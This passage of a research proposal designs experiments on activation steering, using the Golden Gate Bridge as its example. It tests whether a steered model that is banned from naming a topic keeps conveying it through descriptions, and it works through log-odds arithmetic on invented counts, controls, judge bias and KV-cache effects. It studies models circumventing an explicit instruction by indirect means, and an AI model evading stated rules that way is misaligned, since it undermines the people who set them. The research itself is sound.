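The model runs without steering and at three steering strengths. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength as a fraction of the activations' own size:

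h′ = h + α|h|v

Here |h| is the length of the activation vector, and v has length 1. This makes α comparable between layers and models, but some topics still need a larger α than others. When McKenzie and colleagues applied one strength to every feature, the model restarted at most 2.7% of its answers, compared with 7.4% when they set the strength for each feature separately. The researchers should therefore choose three values of α for each topic, at which the model names the topic in about 25%, 50% and 75% of its answers without a ban. They should then use the same values under every ban.

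Each request comes in several versions:

| Version | Line added to the request |
|---|---|
| No ban | (nothing) |
| Word ban | Do not use the name "Golden Gate Bridge". |
| Topic ban | Do not mention or allude to the Golden Gate Bridge in any words. |
| Unrelated ban | Do not use the name "Mount Rushmore". |
| Ban by description | Do not mention or allude to the orange suspension bridge at the mouth of San Francisco Bay. |
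| Negative control | I'm writing this under a poster of the Golden Gate Bridge. |
| Positive control | Make a reader think of the Golden Gate Bridge, but don't let it show that you are trying to. |

The unrelated ban and the ban by description follow Ramnauth and Scassellati. The unrelated ban shows how any extra rule affects an answer. If Mount Rushmore is another of the twenty topics, this ban also shows whether steering toward one thing disrupts how the model handles a ban on something else. Because the model can copy wording from the ban by description, an answer under that ban should count as a description only if it adds an identifying detail that the ban doesn't include.

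The negative control has to mention the bridge in passing, because a model could easily interpret a line like "Your word is 'violin'" as an invitation to use the word. When Holtzman and West gave models a line like this without asking for secrecy, readers matched the stories of four of the five main models to their words 97 to 100% of the time. The added line should also stay in the same part of the prompt throughout, because moving the secret from the system prompt to the user's message made all five models' stories easier to match. For DeepSeek V3.2, the match rate rose from 78% to 94%.

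The positive control tests whether the study can detect a goal at all. The researchers explicitly instruct the unsteered model to convey the bridge, both with and without the word ban. If the model doesn't switch to descriptions when it can't use the name, the measurements aren't sensitive enough to support conclusions about a steered model.

Finally, every ban has two wordings, one neutral and one framed as a game ("Let's play a game in which you can't use the name…"). With four steering levels, five versions and two wordings, the main study has 40 conditions and 40,000 answers, not counting the controls.

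### The log-odds shift

Scorers put each answer in one of four categories, according to its most direct reference to the topic. It can name the bridge, describe it uniquely, contain only associations such as fog, or be neutral. Euphemisms, analogies and allusions count as unique descriptions if they identify the bridge. Suppose that the highest steering strength gives these counts per 1,000 answers:

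| Condition | Name | Unique description | Association | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, no ban | 758 | 38 | 102 | 102 |
| Steering, word ban | 1 | 400 | 299 | 300 |
| No steering, no ban | 17 | 6 | 47 | 930 |
| No steering, word ban | 0 | 6 | 47 | 947 |

Under the ban, the steered model describes the bridge more than ten times as often. The odds of a description against a neutral answer leave out the part of that increase that comes only from the name's disappearance. The change in their logarithm is

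- with steering: log(400/300) − log(38/102) = 0.288 + 0.987 = 1.275
- without steering: log(6/947) − log(6/930) = −0.018

The difference between the two, about 1.29, is the log-odds shift. The ban multiplied the odds of a description by a factor 3.6 times as large in the steered model as in the unsteered one. Salience alone predicts a shift of about 0, since it leaves the odds between permitted continuations unchanged. It would have produced roughly 155 descriptions and 422 neutral answers under the ban, nearly the same ratio as 38 to 102.

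A model with a goal should favor permitted answers that still convey the topic over those that don't, so on this account a goal requires a positive shift. But a goal could still be present when the shift is 0 if the word ban also discouraged descriptions, which is another reason to run the positive control with the same ban.

A positive shift isn't sufficient, because a ban can change the odds in other ways. If naming the bridge in the prompt affects a steered model more than an unsteered one, even in log-odds, priming alone gives a positive shift. The researchers can check this by replacing the ban with the line about the poster and recalculating the shift. If it is still about 1.29, the prohibition contributed nothing. A ban that takes effect late can also produce phrases like "the Golden crossing" when the model has already begun the name, so the researchers should repeat the calculation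 without descriptions that begin with the same words as the name.

Longer answers would create a further problem. Suppose a steered model goes on to name the bridge in 90% of answers that begin by describing it, but in only 76% of those that begin neutrally. Without a ban, 10% of the first group and 24% of the second never name the bridge. With a ban, nearly all answers in both groups avoid the name, so the odds of a description among answers without the name rise by a factor of 2.4. This is a shift of almost 0.9 in log-odds with no goal involved, which is why the main study uses one-sentence answers.

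A thousand answers per condition would also be too few. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the shift runs from about 0.1 to 2.5, mostly because the unsteered model described the bridge only six times in each condition. With 10,000 answers in each unsteered condition and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 0.8 and 1.8. But answers about the same topic resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is larger. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which measures the side effects of steering, estimates its uncertainty by randomly resampling whole concepts 5,000 times. Resampling whole topics in the same way would show whether the shift depended on two or three unusual ones.

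### Scoring without finding too much

A judge who knows the topic will tend to find it. McKenzie and colleagues tried a judge model that knew which topic the steering favored, and had it rate from 0 to 10 how far each answer recovered from that topic. The judge gave its highest-rated answers an average of 8.2, while a person rating the same answers independently gave them an average of 3.3. Some of the answers it credited with recovering had never strayed. Similarly, a judge looking for the Golden Gate Bridge could see a hint of it in any orange sunset. Judges can also be too strict. Louapre's judge sometimes refused to accept a mention of Paris or a large metal structure as a reference to the Eiffel Tower.

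Such errors bias the result most when their rate differs between conditions. Suppose that only salience has an effect, so the steered model under the ban writes 155 descriptions, 422 associations and 422 neutral answers. A judge who knows about the ban might mistake a quarter of the associations for hints. That would raise the count of descriptions to about 260 and produce an apparent shift of 0.5 when the true shift is zero. If the judge misread a quarter of the associations without the ban too, the errors would cancel. The judge should therefore see answers from all conditions in random order, without their prompts. Answers that discuss the rule ("I know I'm not supposed to mention it") reveal the condition, so the researchers should count them separately. They can measure false alarms by having the judge look for the bridge in answers steered toward other topics.

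Blind guessers should see the answers before anyone tells them the topic. In the human study in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, 23 people rated each text on three screens and could not go back. They first rated the fluency of the text alone, then saw the request and rated the text's relevance to it, and only then learned the concept and rated how strongly it was present. The proposed study would ask people to guess the topic before giving any of these ratings. Each person should see at most one answer per topic, or the second guess would no longer be blind. They should also see some unsteered answers, because people may guess a famous bridge by chance.

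Some of the guessers should be people, since the small models that Candussio and colleagues tested often missed words that people found easily. But when more than one person rated a text in the three-screen study, they gave the same score for the presence of the concept only 55% of the time, so each answer needs at least two raters.

The experiment needs separate scores for answer quality. *AxBench* reports that a judge asked for a single overall rating usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the answer followed the request. It also uses a fluency score, because without one a model could do well with disconnected fragments related to the concept and the request.

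If steering makes the output incoherent, the result can be mistaken for either indirection or suppression. A guesser might name the bridge from fragments such as "orange strait towers", although the model hasn't described anything. With still stronger steering, Louapre's model wrote "E E E E E", and its score for mentioning the tower fell again. A scorer would classify that answer as neutral, and under a ban it would look like successful suppression.

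The researchers should set a cutoff for steering strength before they collect any results. For instance, they could drop a strength if fluency or relevance without a ban falls more than 10% below the unsteered level, or if the model can no longer follow an unrelated rule, such as identifying the capital of France without writing "Paris". They should drop every answer at that strength, not just the bad ones, because a ban may change which answers become incoherent, and removing only those could create a difference between conditions. This cutoff might leave little to study in a small model. At the best strength for Louapre's simplest method, fluency averaged 0.78 out of 2, compared with 1.55 for an unsteered model that he had told to mention the tower.

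Louapre recovered some fluency with a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The proposed study cannot use one. In common software the penalty also covers tokens in the prompt, so if the ban names the bridge, the penalty would make that name less likely even if the instruction had no effect. The penalty would also push a model that had just named the bridge toward a paraphrase, which could be mistaken for a deliberate switch to other means.

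### Four further tests

In the first further test, the researchers ban the bridge's name, then add bans on "orange", "San Francisco" and "suspension" one at a time, in an order that varies between runs. A model with the goal of making readers recognise the bridge should keep switching to whatever still identifies it, such as its opening in 1937 or the initials GGB. Under salience bias, the remaining options should keep the same odds relative to one another after each ban. The growing list of banned words itself describes the bridge, so the researchers should repeat the test by blocking the words during decoding, which adds nothing to the prompt.

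In the second test, after a few answers, the user says that someone reading them has worked out what they have in common, or that the reader is still puzzled, without naming the topic. A model whose goal is for the reader to recognise the bridge should drop the subject if the reader has worked it out and become more explicit if the reader is still puzzled. These conversations have to be short because steered replies can get worse over many turns. When *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* steered Qwen3 8B for 20 turns with one simple kind of vector, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36% at the start to 10% at the end.

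The third test lets the model mention the topic once, by writing the first sentence of its answer for it. In half of the answers that sentence names the bridge, and in the other half it is a neutral sentence of the same length. Giving permission in the prompt ("You may mention it once") would partly test obedience. Salience bias predicts more references to the bridge in the rest of the answer after the sentence that names it than after the neutral one, while a goal of writing the name predicts fewer.

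In the fourth test, the researchers switch the steering off partway through a longer answer. The model may keep writing about the bridge after that simply because it has already written about it. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes an extreme case where steering only the last token of the prompt made a model begin with "Sorry" and then complete a refusal with no further steering. The model also stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, and reuses them when it processes later tokens. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) steers a model by changing only these stored results, so they can carry an influence forward by themselves.

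The researchers should therefore compare two continuations of the steered passage. In one, the model keeps the results it stored while it was being steered. In the other, the unsteered model reads the same passage and computes new ones. The words are the same in both cases, so any difference between the continuations comes from the steering's effect on the stored results.

Any effect that remains might be only a leftover representation of the bridge. To look for a goal, the researchers could impose the word ban after switching off the steering and calculate the shift again. There is some reason to expect only a small shift. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added vectors at one layer and subtracted them at a later one. In all fourteen cases, this removed the effect on the task unless the subtraction came late in the network, so the model had not quickly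 turned the added vector into a self-sustaining state. However, those tests tracked the effect through the layers, not over a long answer.

### What each explanation predicts

In the table, "goal" means the goal of making a reader recognise the bridge, unless it states another.

| Test | Goal | Salience bias | Priming by the ban | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds shift under a word ban | positive | about 0 | about 0 if steering doesn't amplify priming, otherwise positive | positive only if steering adds to the teasing |
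| Passing mention instead of a ban | no shift | no shift | same shift as with the ban | no shift |
| Game instead of neutral wording | little difference | little difference | little difference | far more teasing, even without steering |
| Successive bans | moves to routes that still identify the bridge | remaining routes keep their relative odds | more references as the list grows, but not with a decoding block | more jokes about the rules |
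| Reader has guessed | stops | no change | no change | concedes or celebrates |
| One mention supplied | stops if the goal was to write the name | more references | more references | depends on the game |
| Steering off | may outlast what the text explains | falls to what the text and stored results explain | continues at the unsteered level | continues while the game does |

Role-play is harder to isolate than the row on wording suggests, because steering alone can make a model more playful. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) gives an example in which an unsteered model answered a question seriously, while the steered version added "just kidding, I am perfect". A steered model might therefore tease the user even after a neutral request. Steering the model toward Mount Rushmore while forbidding it to mention the bridge would show how much of the teasing comes from steering in general.

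Researchers could also test for priming in the unsteered model by measuring the bridge feature under a ban and after a passing mention. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B*, a LessWrong post, reports that the difference between "think about" and "don't think about" a concept shows up much more clearly in sparse-autoencoder features than in Lindsey's original measure. If the feature is equally active in both cases, the ban primes the topic no more than a passing mention does.

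Salience bias is still hardest to distinguish from the goal of staying on the subject, because no guess or mention would fulfil that goal. But a model with that goal that can't use the name should turn to anything else about the bridge, so both associations and descriptions should become more common relative to neutral answers. In the invented counts, associations are as common as neutral answers both before and after the ban, so those counts would favor the goal of making a reader recognise the bridge over the goal of staying on the subject.
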